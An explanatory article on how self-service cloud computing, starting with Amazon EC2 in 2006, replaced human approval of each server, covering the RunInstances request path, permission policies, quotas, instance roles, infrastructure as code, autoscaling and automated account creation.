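# Self-service cloud computing and the end of human approval for each machine

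## How did people get a server before Amazon EC2, and what changed?

In self-service cloud computing, customers rent computers over the internet and start each one with a software request that nobody at the rental company has to approve. Amazon popularised this with its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which opened in August 2006. Amazon's software checks each request, and the server is running a few minutes later. The process is the same whether the request comes from an engineer, a company's own software or an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps), provided the sender has valid credentials and somebody is paying. Before 2006, a company usually waited weeks for a server, and several people had to agree to it.

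EC2 began with one kind of machine in one location. By August 2026, it had more than 1,200 kinds in 39 regions, according to *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*, a post by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

### The basic terms

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. It might send out web pages, hold a database or run a long calculation. Physically, it is a box in a rack, in a room with ample electricity and cooling.

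A virtual machine is a server made of software. VMware's *Server Virtualization* (2004), a sales briefing from the company that led the market for the technology, defines it as "a software construct that appears as if it were a physical server". Several virtual machines can share one physical server. Each has its own operating system, which runs as it would on physical hardware, and if one virtual machine crashes, the others keep running. Because a virtual machine is software, another program can create one without anyone having to install a new physical server. An instance is one virtual server that a customer rents.

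An API (application programming interface) is the set of structured requests that one program can send to another. An API call is one such request, here to a cloud provider. Provisioning means allocating and starting computing resources, such as a server, for a user. A customer's account is the provider's record of that customer's resources, permissions and charges. Credentials are the secret keys or temporary tokens that prove a request comes from someone entitled to use the account. Self-service cloud computing removed per-instance approval, which is a person's decision to allow a particular server before it starts.

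### Buying a server

In a large company in the early 2000s, a team that wanted a server first submitted a request describing the application, how much memory and disk it needed, and the deadline. Someone who held a budget had to agree to pay. The purchasing department then sent the manufacturer a purchase order, a document that commits a company to buy stated goods at a stated price. When the server arrived some time later, data-centre staff found a place for it and connected the power. Other staff installed an operating system, put the machine on the network, and eventually someone gave the team the login details.

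Most of the time it took to get a server was spent waiting. *Halving the time to get a new server*, an undated account of the process at one trading firm, gives about 30 working days from request to handover. The staff mapped each stage with sticky notes on a wall, recording how long it took and how much of that time was useful work. Useful work made up 6% of the total, or about two days. The rest of the time, the request sat in queues between teams. Nobody owned a request from start to finish, and when the manager gave each one a single owner, the total time fell by a third. Moving one decision to an earlier stage cut the remaining time by a third.

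The firm's last fix was to put a small stock of standard servers in each data centre before anyone asked for them, so that a requester could have one within a couple of hours. Restocking still took about 12 days, but the requester no longer had to wait for it. A cloud provider does much the same on a much larger scale. People still order, deliver and install the hardware, but they do it before the customer asks for a server.

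Waiting thirty days for a new server was quite good by the standards of the time. Cisco, the network equipment maker, was running more than 11,000 servers for its own staff in early 2007, and its *Data Center Case Study* reports delays of 12 weeks or more for a new one. Covenant Health, a hospital group in Tennessee, needed a month or more, according to Waters (2006) in *The reality of virtualization*. *An Enterprise Private Cloud Architecture and Implementation Roadmap* (Chahal, Hahn-Steichen and colleagues, 2010) says that months were normal in Intel's conventional computing environment. These figures mostly come from organisations explaining why they had bought something faster, so a reader might fairly discount the longest of them. But VMware gave the shortest estimate, even though it was selling the faster alternative. It put the time at 3 to 10 days to procure the hardware and 1 to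 4 hours to set it up.

What were all these people checking? Companies spread the checks across departments and did not always write them down, but five recur.

- Need. Someone had to say what the server was for and guess how big it should be. The guess had to cover growth as well as the present. In AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the blog post that launched EC2, the company's evangelist Jeff Barr described customers forecasting their traffic and paying in advance for enough hardware to survive a sudden burst of it.
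- Budget. Cisco reckoned about $7,000 for a standard server with two processors, and a buyer would typically write off such a machine over three or five years. Government was slower still. *Will the Public Sector Cloud Deliver Value?*, a vendor-sponsored paper from 2009, describes a US federal funding cycle that began with a detailed business case 15 to 18 months ahead of approved funding.
- A named owner. Staff had to hand the finished machine to somebody, so a team's name went with it. The trading firm shows how loose this could be in practice, since for a long time no single person there answered for a request while it was moving.
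- Security and the risk of breaking something. VMware allowed days or weeks of "change management preparation", the formal review that comes before alterations to running systems, for moving an application to a new server. The published evidence is thinnest here, and practice must have varied a lot between a bank and a small web company.
- Physical capacity. Somebody had to establish that the building could take another machine. Mike Matthews, who ran Cisco's virtualization programme, said that as the data centres filled up it took more and more planning to find a spot with space, power and cooling.

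Every check except the last, which concerned the building, was about whether the company wanted this server. Without anyone having to plan it, these checks also meant that several people knew about a machine before it ran and could have said no.

### Hosting firms, virtualization and Sun's grid

Hosting firms had been renting out servers for years before 2006. Their customers needed no purchase order for hardware and no room to put it in, but they did need a steady use for the machine. Barr had run projects at such sites earlier in his career, and in AWS's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2* he complained of inflexible long-term commitments and the difficulty of growing on demand. In *Commodity Grid Computing with Amazon's S3 and EC2* (2007), the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel compared prices a few months after EC2 opened. Pair.com rented out a dedicated server with 600 GB of monthly traffic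 for $249 a month. An EC2 machine with more memory and disk came to $72, plus $120 for the same traffic. Pair's price included round-the-clock monitoring and support, which Amazon did not offer, so the real gap was smaller. Garfinkel's stronger point was that Pair would not let customers start 50 machines and shut them down the same afternoon.

Companies could shorten the wait by running virtual machines on their own servers. Covenant Health had been buying separate servers to keep its applications apart, and each server used only 5 to 10% of its capacity. Virtual machines cut its provisioning time from a month or more to less than a day. Cisco aimed to provision machines within three days and could do it in a few hours when necessary. The technology was still new, though. Waters cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that no more than 5% of the operating systems installed in 2005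 went onto virtual machines.

Virtualization took the hardware out of the trading firm's problem, but people still had to handle each request. In an undated post on its company blog, VMware admitted that its own IT department took anywhere from three days to eight weeks to provision a machine, although copying a virtual machine takes five to ten minutes. The copying was often less than a tenth of the effort. The rest was emails, forms and small manual tasks. Several people did these in turn, each with a queue of other work, so the organisation was now the slowest part of the process.

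The closest service to EC2 before its launch came from Sun Microsystems, a maker of large computers. Sun planned to rent out a grid of its machines to the public at $1 per processor per hour, with no contract to negotiate. *Sun Close to Launching Public Grid* (BetaNews, 2006) reported that the grid would start with 5,000 processors and take payment through PayPal. *Sun Grid Open for Business* (Burt, 2006) reported that the grid opened on 22 March 2006 and that anyone in the United States with a credit card and a web browser could buy time on it. Sun had intended to open it about a year earlier.

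Part of the delay came from a question about who the customers were. Sun's president, Jonathan Schwartz, said that the federal government classed the company's servers as munitions and wanted to know everyone who used them. The result, according to McMillan, in *Security to blame for Sun Grid stumble*, was that Sun shut out users in certain countries and made each new user wait 24 hours while it checked for violations of export controls. IT World Canada likewise attached the wait to new accounts, while Boulton (2006), in *Grid Computing For Sale, PayPal Accepted*, had it run from the order. If the first two are right, Sun had moved the check from the machine to the customer, who passed it once and could then buy as many hours as the grid had to sell. (What cloud providers now check when somebody signs up is a longer story.)

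Large customers also set their own conditions. McMillan also reports that an unnamed bank wanted Sun to guarantee that the bank's data would never be lost and to take the blame if anybody got hold of it. Sun turned down the deal.

### The launch of EC2

Amazon announced EC2 on 24 August 2006, promising to reduce the time to obtain and start a new server "to minutes" (AWS 2006). It offered one type of machine in one location, northern Virginia. The machine had roughly the power of a 1.7 GHz Intel Xeon processor, with 1.75 GB of memory and 160 GB of disk, and cost 10 cents an hour, charged to the customer's AWS account. Anything stored on an instance was lost when the instance stopped. Barr later conceded that one could easily argue that any of the missing features was a must-have, but observed that customers started using the service anyway.

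To get a server, a customer first prepared a disk image, which is a packaged copy of an operating system and the programs to run on it, and stored it with Amazon. The customer then made an API call to start a virtual machine from that image, and could repeat the call to start more. Each account could run up to 20 machines at once without anyone at Amazon approving each one. Customers could run more "by special arrangement", so a person at Amazon still decided whether to raise the limit.

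Garfinkel explained that EC2 checked a digital signature where a human approver would have asked about need, budget and ownership. The customer's program signed each command with a private key, a secret that belonged to one account, and anyone who had the key could start machines, stop them and change their firewall settings. A valid signature showed that the sender held the key, but not why the sender wanted a server or whether a person had typed the command. Garfinkel thought the cryptography was sound but the arrangement around it was poor, because customers downloaded the key from Amazon's website with an ordinary username and password. A thief who controlled the customer's email could reset the password and then download the key.

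EC2 began with only an API, and a web interface followed three years later, according to *History of APIs* (kinlane, 2011). That fits with AWS's *Big Day for Amazon EC2*, which in October 2008 still listed a point-and-click management console among the plans for the following year. In the meantime, customers ran small programs that Amazon supplied, wrote their own, or used a browser extension that sent the API calls for them. Because every early customer operated EC2 through software, they could automate it from the start, and a script that started one server could start twenty with a loop.

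Amazon did limit who could join at first. EC2 began as a beta, or public trial, with a fixed number of places. Barr's *EC2 Beta Expansion* explained that Amazon emailed invitations to developers who had expressed interest, took other requests in the order they arrived, and put latecomers on a waiting list. Barr's *Additional EC2 Beta Spots Now Open* later announced that Amazon had cleared the list, and that everyone on it with a valid payment method and access to Amazon's storage service could now use EC2. Barr named no other condition, so the waiting list seems to have served only to ration Amazon's hardware.

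EC2 opened to everybody on 16 October 2007, the date of the press release in which Amazon (2007) dropped the limit on new registrations. From then on, any developer could sign up and start a server the same day, though EC2 stayed formally in beta for another year. The company's own list of product news, in AWS's *Amazon EC2* (2007), dates the opening to 22 October. It describes the same event, including the two larger types of machine that arrived with it, but was updated six days later.

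### What the first customers did with it

Garfinkel was collecting quotes for a large server, with 10 to 20 terabytes of storage, when EC2 appeared. He put the purchase on hold and tried renting. A forensics research job that kept one workstation busy for a month could run on 30 EC2 machines in a day or 60 in half a day, for about $72 either way. Buying servers would not have given him that choice, because he would still have owned all 60 after the job finished. He expected to save tens of thousands of dollars by renting, though he would not have trusted a business to EC2 without a signed contract.

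The best-known early case comes from the *New York Times*, where a developer wanted to turn the paper's archive, back to 1851, into 11 million PDF files. According to insideHPC's *NY Times* (2008), he loaded 4 terabytes of source material into Amazon's storage and tested some simple scripts on four instances. To his surprise, the test worked, and he ran the whole job on 100 machines in under 24 hours, producing 1.5 terabytes of PDFs. At 10 cents an hour each, 100 machines for a full day cost $240, before charges for storage and data transfer. His managers still had to approve the idea, and he wrote that its simplicity was how he "got the folks in charge to agree" to it, but his scripts handled how many servers it needed.

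In April 2008 Animoto, a start-up that made music videos from people's photographs, changed its Facebook application so that every new user automatically got a first video. Its membership grew from 25,000 on Monday to 250,000 by Thursday. Barr's *Animoto* reports that the company used between 50 and 100 instances in the preceding month, then about 400 on Tuesday, 900 on Wednesday and 3,400 by Friday morning. Those 3,400 instances cost at least $340 an hour. No purchasing department could have kept up with that growth, and it is hard to see what basis anyone would have had for deciding whether to approve the 2,000th server.

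Still, Animoto is weaker evidence for computing without limits than it looks. The standard ceiling was 20 instances, so Amazon must have raised it for Animoto at some point. Amazon also already knew the company, having quoted its chief executive in a press release in October 2007. AWS wrote later that year that requests for hundreds or thousands of extra instances were "granted all the time", which means that customers still needed approval, from a person or an automated system, to exceed the ceiling.

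Large companies noticed the difference too. Eli Lilly, the drug maker, started a rented cluster of 64 machines for a genetics problem, finished the work and shut everything down within 20 minutes, for $6.40. *Pharmaceuticals Test-Drive the Cloud* (Miller, 2009) quotes the company's Dave Powers as saying that getting the same cluster "installed and qualified" in-house took 12 weeks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 12 weeks included not only delay but also testing that a drug company may need, which the rented cluster didn't go through.

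### The NIST definition

By 2011 many companies were selling something they called cloud computing, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a definition. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five essential characteristics. The first is "on-demand self-service", which means a consumer can provision computing capabilities alone and automatically, "without requiring human interaction with each service provider". The other four are that customers reach the service over a network, they share a common pool of machines, they can expand and shrink their use quickly, and the provider meters what they consume.

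The last four words of that phrase limit it to interaction with the provider's staff. The consumer no longer has to go through a salesperson, the hosting firm's technician or the operator who sets up the machine, but may still need approval from the consumer's own manager, finance department or security team. The consumer may be a company of 80,000 people, and the definition doesn't cover how such a company decides who may provision what.

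NIST also recognises the private cloud, which serves a single organisation and which that organisation may run itself. The provider is then the company's own IT department, so on-demand self-service means that employees can get a server without a colleague in IT setting it up. Intel was building a cloud of this kind when Chahal and colleagues described it, and they wanted business groups to acquire capacity for themselves "within pre-defined limits", which somebody at Intel still had to set. Four years later, Intel's *Private Cloud Infrastructure as a Service* (2014) reported that provisioning time had dropped from 90 days to 45 minutes. By NIST's definition, a company that requires two managers to sign a form before any engineer may send an API call is still using on-demand self-service, just as much as one that lets its software start servers automatically.

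## What happens between an API call and a running machine?

To get a server from EC2 today, a program sends an API call named RunInstances, and Amazon's software returns either a new machine or an error. Suppose a caller (the person or program that sends the request) asks for two small machines in northern Virginia. The request goes through eight steps, normally without anyone at Amazon looking at it.

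| Step | What makes the request fail | How long it takes | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Wrong key, altered request or old timestamp | Well under a second | Someone at the customer created the credentials |
| Permission policies | No rule allows the launch, or a rule forbids it | Well under a second | The customer's administrators wrote the rules |
| Validation | Missing or incompatible settings | Well under a second | Nobody |
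| Quota | The launch would take the account over its ceiling | Well under a second | Amazon's staff may handle a request for a higher ceiling |
| Capacity | Too few free machines of that type | Seconds at most | Amazon's staff installed the hardware beforehand |
| Placement and boot | Damaged disk image, or a fault in the hardware | Under a minute to several minutes | Nobody |
| Metering | Cannot fail the request | Runs as long as the machine does | Somebody pays the bill |
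| Audit log | Cannot fail the request | Entry usually appears within minutes | Somebody may read it |

The caller gets a reply after the first five steps, and most of the remaining wait is for the machine to start. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* puts authentication before the permission policy checks. The order of the later checks in the table is an informed guess.

The exceptions apply to whole accounts, which Amazon can block, or hold while it verifies the customer. Requests from that account may then fail with an error that refers the customer to Amazon's support staff, according to AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API*.

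Some of these automatic refusals are nearly as old as EC2. *Programming Amazon Web Services* (Murty, 2008) lists the error replies in the August 2007 version of the API, including one for an unauthorised user and one for too few available machines.

### The request

According to AWS's *RunInstances*, the reference page for the call, the caller has to name a disk image and give a minimum and a maximum number of machines. Nearly everything else is optional. The example comes to five lines:

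```
Action=RunInstances
ImageId=ami-0abc1234
InstanceType=t2.small
MinCount=1
MaxCount=2
```

A t2.small has one virtual processor and 2 GB of memory. This caller hasn't specified a network or firewall rules, so EC2 uses the account's defaults. The call has no required field for what the machines are for or who approved them. A caller can attach optional labels, called tags, to record details such as a cost centre.

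Two optional fields are useful to programs that run unattended. One is a unique identifier for the request. If the reply gets lost, the program can resend the request with the same identifier, and EC2 won't start a second pair of machines. The other passes data to the new machine, often a script that runs at first boot, so the machine can begin work without anyone logging in.

### The signature

The caller's credentials have two parts. The access key ID works like a username and travels with the request. The secret access key stays with the caller, who uses it to compute a signature, a string of 64 characters that Amazon can check. Amazon's software libraries do this automatically, so few programmers ever write the code themselves. As AWS documents it, the calculation has four stages:

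1. Write the request in a standard form, with its fields in alphabetical order, so that the caller and Amazon work from exactly the same text.
2. Run that text through SHA-256, a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint.
3. Join the fingerprint to the date and time, the region and the name of the service. The result is the string to sign.
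4. Derive a signing key from the secret, and use it to compute the signature from the string.

The last stage uses HMAC, a way of hashing that takes a key as well as a text. Nobody can feasibly work out the right output without the key, and the output doesn't give the key away. For a request to EC2 in northern Virginia (region us-east-1) on 5 December 2026, the calculation is:

```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, "20261205")
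k2 = HMAC(k1, "us-east-1")
k3 = HMAC(k2, "ec2")
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, string to sign)
```

The signing key, k4, is derived from the date, region and service, among other inputs. A thief who stole only k4 could use it for just one day, in one region and with one service, while one who stole the secret could use it for anything its permissions allowed until someone cancelled it.

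Amazon checks the signature using its own copy of the secret. Its software finds the secret that goes with the access key ID, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signature. If they differ, EC2 rejects the request.

A match shows that whoever signed the request had the secret, and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The timestamp also stops an eavesdropper from resending a valid request much later. AWS says a request must usually arrive within five minutes of its timestamp, though its list of EC2 errors gives the limit as 15.

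AWS says another purpose of signing is to verify the requester's identity, but that identity is only the name attached to the key in Amazon's records. As in 2006, anyone or anything with the key can produce a valid signature, whether an engineer, an AI agent or a thief.

A matching signature could also have come from Amazon, since Amazon has the secret too. For requests that span several regions, AWS offers a newer variant in which the caller signs with a private key and Amazon needs only the public key to check the signature.

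### Permission policies

By this point Amazon's software has matched the request to an account and to an identity within it, such as a user named Alice. It then collects all the permission policies that apply. The logic that AWS (2025) describes comes down to three rules:

- EC2 refuses every request by default.
- A request can succeed only if a policy explicitly allows it.
- If any policy explicitly denies the request, it fails, however many others allow it.

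The root user, the identity that comes with a new account, is the exception to the first two. It has full access by default, so careful companies avoid using it for daily work.

The following policy permits small machines and blocks large ones. It is adapted from AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API*:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
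      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "*" },
    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Condition": { "StringNotEquals": {
        "ec2:InstanceType": ["t2.micro", "t2.small"] } },
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*" }
  ]
}
```

The first rule allows launches in general. The second denies launches of any instance type except t2.micro and t2.small. The rules therefore permit the two t2.small machines in the example. If the same caller asks for a p5.48xlarge, which has eight Nvidia H100 AI chips, EC2 rejects the request under the second rule.

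AWS also gives a version that allows only the two small types and has no deny rule. It has the same effect until someone adds another policy that allows bigger machines, which a deny rule would still block. A company with many accounts can also set a deny rule above the account level, where the administrators of a single account can't remove it. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* includes a rule of only a few lines that blocks every launch except those of t2.micro machines.

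Administrators can also restrict the region, disk image and network, among other things, or require encrypted disks. In one of AWS's examples, a launch fails unless the caller tags the machine with the environment "production" and the purpose "webserver". This is the closest the process comes to the old question of what a server is for, but the software only compares text, so a caller can label a machine "webserver", pass the check and then use it to mine cryptocurrency.

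The policy above has two gaps. It doesn't limit how many small machines the caller can start. It also doesn't let the caller shut them down, because AWS treats launching and terminating as separate permissions.

If a request includes a setting named DryRun, EC2 checks whether the caller has permission and reports the result without starting a machine. An engineer can use this to test a new policy, but a thief can also use it to find out what a stolen key can do.

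People take part in this step only by writing the policies. They may have done so years earlier, without any particular machine in mind.

### Validation, quota and capacity

EC2 then checks that the request makes sense. The disk image must exist, and the machine type must support it. The firewall rules and subnet that the caller names must belong to the same virtual network. If the image contains paid software, the account must have subscribed to it. If a check fails, EC2 returns an error code, usually with an explanation, and a program can correct the mistake and try again at once.

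The quota limits how much the account can run. EC2 measures this in vCPUs, or virtual processors, and counts them separately for each region, excluding those of stopped machines. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives the example of an account with a quota of 256 vCPUs for standard machines, which could run 32 machines with 8 vCPUs each or 16 machines with 16 each.

Different families of machine have different quotas. In the edition of that page for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, the default is 5 vCPUs for standard machines and zero for the families with AI chips. Under those defaults, a new account could start the two t2.small machines, which use two vCPUs in total, but no machines with GPUs, even if its permission policies allowed them. Defaults elsewhere may differ.

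The arithmetic is the same for GPU machines once an account has a quota for them. In AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, a customer with a quota of eight vCPUs wants three GPU machines of four vCPUs each. Two fit, and the third needs a quota of 12. Amazon raises some quotas automatically as an account's use grows, and customers can also request an increase, which sometimes involves a person. A launch that would exceed the quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. EC2 doesn't queue it for someone to review.

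EC2 also limits how fast each account can send requests in each region. AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors* explains that this limit protects the service's performance. A program that exceeds it gets an error and has to wait before trying again. For large jobs, AWS recommends medium-sized requests, such as five for 100 machines each instead of one for 500.

Finally, EC2 looks for physical servers with spare room in an Availability Zone, which is one or more data centres inside a region. If it can't find room for the caller's minimum number of machines, it starts none. Otherwise it starts as many as it can, up to the maximum. The caller in the example set a minimum of one and a maximum of two, so if EC2 has room for only one t2.small, the caller gets one.

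Data-centre staff used to do this search by hand for each new server. A customer who runs into a shortage can wait, ask for fewer machines, or try another type or zone.

Amazon can also slow down launches for everybody. An outage in northern Virginia began late on 19 October 2025 and ended the following afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. It affected the internal system that manages EC2's physical servers, called DropletWorkflow Manager in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* Amazon throttled new launches during the recovery (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Engineers presumably made that decision, but they were protecting the system and did not need to judge why any particular customer wanted a machine.

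### Placement, boot and billing

Once EC2 accepts the request, it replies with an identifier for each new machine, its private network address and the state "pending". The machine type the caller chose determines the hardware it runs on. Amazon then sets the machine up, which includes copying the disk image, according to Salesforce's training course *Review the Amazon EC2 Instance Lifecycle and Pricing*. The operating system starts from that image, and the state changes to "running".

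For a small Linux machine, this usually takes less than a minute. Windows machines often need several minutes, and whole physical servers take longer. A machine can still fail at this stage. For example, if the image is damaged or encrypted with a key the caller has no permission to use, the machine goes straight from "pending" to "terminated".

Charging starts when the machine reaches the "running" state. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* specifies billing by the second, with a one-minute minimum, even if the machine sits idle. There are exceptions, such as machines that run SUSE Linux, which AWS bills by the full hour.

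RunInstances has no field for a budget or an end date. Unless someone has arranged otherwise, the machines keep running and adding charges until a person or a program stops them. The customer sees the charges only after a delay.

### The log entry

Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, records every EC2 API call, including those that people make by clicking buttons in the web console. By default, AWS keeps the last 90 days of records, which customers can search but can't alter, and customers can arrange to keep records for longer. Each entry gives the time of the request, its details, the internet address it came from and the identity behind it.

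AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes how the log identifies a caller. If the request used Alice's key, the entry names Alice, even if a script sent it. If an AWS service, such as autoscaling, made the request, the entry names that service. Another field can show that the credentials came from an EC2 instance.

The closest thing to evidence that a human was involved is the multi-factor authentication field, which records whether the user also proved possession of a second device, such as a phone that generates codes. If they did, somebody probably had the device when the session began, but may have handed the session to a script soon after.

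Entries also include a "user agent", a short text naming the program that sent the request. The program supplies this text itself, and AWS tells customers to leave it out of the signature because equipment along the way often changes it. A script could therefore be falsely labeled as a web browser.

Administrators can make the log more informative, for example by requiring people to state who they are when they switch to a shared set of permissions. AWS then attaches that name to everything they do with those permissions. But the log is still only a record, and the machines have probably been running for a while by the time anyone reads the entry.

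### Machines that start machines

A program that signs requests needs credentials. AWS can supply them through a role, which is safer than having someone copy a secret key onto the machine where the program runs. A role is an identity with its own permission policies that a user or machine can take on temporarily. An administrator creates the role, and the caller can then name it when starting an instance.

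Once the instance is running, AWS gives it temporary credentials for the role through the metadata service, an internal address that programs on the machine can query. AWS makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so the machine always has a valid set. Programs use these to sign their requests, adding a token that marks the credentials as temporary.

If the role's policies allow RunInstances, a program on the first machine can start a second. Companies use this for routine work. A controlling machine might monitor a queue of videos waiting for conversion, start ten more machines when the queue gets long, and remove them when it is empty. The person who set this up isn't involved in the launches. An AI agent running on such a machine could start others in the same way.

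The second machine can have its own role, which can allow it to start a third. To assign that role, the first machine needs the PassRole permission, which controls the roles a caller may give to a new machine. Without this control, a program with few permissions could start a machine with many and act through it. All machines in the chain share the account's quota in each region.

Shutting down the first machine doesn't stop the ones it started. They also keep running after the credentials that launched them have expired, so ending the chain requires finding every machine in it. The audit log helps because it shows which role made each request.

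AWS notes that an instance can have only one such role at a time, and that all the programs on it share that role. An intruder who takes over a minor program on the controlling machine may therefore be able to start machines too. AWS also warns that some software, including web proxies, can accidentally expose the credentials to outsiders.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Requests to Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure go through much the same steps, but callers prove their identity differently. They usually exchange their credentials for an access token, a string that typically works for about an hour, and attach it to each request. *Creating AWS request signatures* (2021) points out that an AWS signature shows both that a request is authentic and that nobody has altered it, while an access token shows only that it is authentic. Encrypted connections make up for most of the difference, but anyone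 who steals a token can use it until it expires.

Google's permission system also refuses requests by default and lets administrators write deny rules that override permissions. In Azure, administrators normally use a separate service, Azure Policy, to block large machines. Google and Microsoft both set quotas for each region. They can also give a running machine an identity with temporary credentials, which Google calls a service account and Microsoft calls a managed identity.

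## Why did companies stop approving each machine?

Many companies stopped asking a manager to sign for each machine, partly because the manager's time began to cost more than the machine. A manager who signed for a $7,000 server committed the company to it for three to five years. EC2's first machine cost 10 cents an hour, and an engineer could shut it down within hours. If a manager earns $60 an hour, one minute spent reading a request costs as much as running that machine for ten hours.

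Cheap machines can still add up to a large bill, so people in these companies still make decisions about servers. But they decide earlier and about larger things, such as a file that describes a whole system or a limit on how many machines may run.

### Infrastructure as code

Infrastructure as code means describing servers and networks in text files that software turns into running resources. Here is a small example in the format of Terraform, a widely used tool for the job:

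```
resource "aws_instance" "worker" {
  count         = 4
  ami           = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type = "t2.small"
}
```

The file describes an end state of four small machines made from one disk image. When someone runs Terraform, it compares the file with what already exists and makes the API calls needed for the two to match. The first run starts four machines, and a second run starts none because four already exist. If someone changes the 4 to a 6, the next run starts two more.

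Companies keep these files in version control, a system that stores every past version and records who changed what. A change to the servers then typically goes like this:

1. An engineer edits a copy of the file and proposes the new version.
2. Software works out the consequences and posts a summary, such as "2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".
3. A colleague reads the edit and the summary, then approves it or asks for something different.
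4. A pipeline, which is software that runs a fixed series of steps after each approval, sends the API calls using its own credentials.

In this example the colleague knows exactly what will start. But changing the 4 to 400 takes two more keystrokes and goes through the same review. Many files don't contain the number. If the second line reads `count = var.workers`, the person or program that runs the file supplies the number at that moment. A central team often publishes one template for the whole company, and the person who reviews it can't know how many machines it will produce, or for whom. That reviewer is approving a kind of machine, with its disk image, network and permissions, in any quantity and for as long as the template stays in use.

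For some purposes, reviewing a template is a better check than approving each machine. A security specialist can spend an afternoon on one template, which nobody would do for each of 200 nearly identical requests. But any mistake in the template, such as a port left open to the internet, appears in every machine made from it.

Version control also preserves the approvals. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), an annual survey of software teams by a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, recommends using it as the official record of who wrote and who approved each change. An auditor can then find out who wrote and who approved any line of the file, whereas at the trading firm with the sticky notes, nobody was responsible for a request while it was moving. DORA also suggests automatic thresholds, with which a company can block any change that would raise its computing or storage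 costs by more than a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

None of this works if engineers can bypass the file. Someone with permission to call RunInstances can still start a machine by hand, without review. Careful companies therefore take launch permission away from most people and give it to the pipeline's role. Amazon's audit log then records the pipeline as the caller, so an investigator has to check the version history to find out who made the change.

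### Autoscaling

Autoscaling software measures how busy a group of machines is and starts or stops machines to keep the load near a target, so nobody has to edit the file when demand changes. AWS dates its Auto Scaling service to 2009, three years after EC2 opened.

The simplest version of the rule is one line of arithmetic, with the result rounded up:

```
new number = current number × current load ÷ target load
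```

Suppose a shop's website runs on 10 machines with a target average load of 50%, and an advertisement pushes the load to 80%. Bringing it back to 50% takes 16 machines, since 10 × 80 ÷ 50 = 16, so the software starts six more from the template. The only human decisions about how many machines to run were the target and the maximum, which somebody may have set a year earlier.

The utilization target is a budget decision. At 50%, the company pays for about twice the computing it uses so that it can absorb a surge while new machines boot. At 80%, the original ten machines would have been enough.

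The maximum matters when demand is higher than anyone planned for. If it is 12, the software stops adding machines at 12, each runs at about 67%, and customers may notice the site slowing down. The maximum also limits the bill. Forty machines at 10 cents an hour can't cost more than $96 a day, so a manager who approves a maximum of 40 has in effect approved spending up to that amount.

It matters even more when the load isn't real demand. If a programming error keeps every machine 100% busy however many there are, the rule turns 10 machines into 20, then 40, and keeps doubling unless something caps it. The rule responds the same way whether the load comes from paying customers, a bug or an attacker flooding the site with requests. A purchasing department would probably have asked why the shop suddenly needed 40 servers.

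The same rule removes machines at night. If the load on the 16 machines falls to 20%, the formula gives 6.4, which rounds up to seven, so the software shuts down nine. It starts new ones the next morning. Amazon's version removes machines more gradually than it adds them. Autoscaling also replaces machines that fail, so a group that nobody has changed for months may still launch instances every day.

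### Creating whole accounts

Large organisations also use software to create accounts, each of which can hold any number of machines. A big company may have hundreds of accounts, often one for each team or project. This keeps the bills separate and makes it hard for an intruder or a faulty script in one account to damage the others.

On AWS, a company groups its accounts under a management account, which pays for all of them, so a new account doesn't need its own payment card. A program with the right permission can create one by calling the CreateAccount API, which needs little more than a name and an email address. Google Cloud and Azure have similar arrangements, although Google calls the unit a project and Microsoft calls it a subscription. Microsoft calls the automated process "subscription vending".

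In a typical company, an engineer requests an account by filling in a form with the team's name, a cost centre and the account's purpose. A pipeline creates the account, turns on logging and connects it to the company network. The company's deny rules, which are set above the account level, apply from the start. Some companies have a person approve each form, and others approve it automatically. Even where a person approves the form, that one decision covers everything the team later runs inside the account. Each team therefore answers the old questions about need, budget and ownership only once.

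Permission to create accounts can be more powerful than permission to launch machines, because each AWS account has its own quotas. One account with a quota of 5 vCPUs can run five single-vCPU machines, so ten such accounts can run 50. AWS does limit how many accounts an organisation may have, and the deny rules still apply to new ones. A company that watches only the number of machines in each account could still miss this growth.

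### 130 million launches a day

At its annual conference in late 2021, AWS said that EC2 was launching 60 million instances a day, which the analyst firm RedMonk converted to 694 a second. Three years later, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, put the number at 130 million a day, according to TechRadar's *AWS re:Invent 2024* (2024). That is about 1,500 a second and implies growth of 29% a year.

AWS did not update the count in its August 2026 anniversary post, but a rougher measure suggests that growth continued at least into 2025. AWS reported that its audit log, CloudTrail, processed more than 2.5 trillion events during Amazon's Prime Day sale in 2025, compared with 976 billion in 2024. The sale lasted four days in 2025 and two in 2024, so the daily rate rose by about 28%. CloudTrail records many kinds of activity besides launches, so the match with 29% may be a coincidence. If launches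 have kept growing at that pace, EC2 now starts more than 200 million machines a day.

Reviewing 130 million launches a day at one minute each would take 130 million minutes. An eight-hour workday has 480 minutes, so the job would need about 270,000 people, or closer to 380,000 if they had weekends off. But the trading firm put about two days of useful work into each server. At that rate, the job would need 260 million people, more than the entire American workforce.

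The arithmetic is a strong argument against review by Amazon's staff but a weaker one against review by customers, because the launches are spread over a great many companies. A company that starts 20 machines a day could easily review each one. But once a colleague has approved the template and the maximum number of machines, a reviewer has as little information to judge by as anyone reviewing Animoto's 2,000th server would have had.

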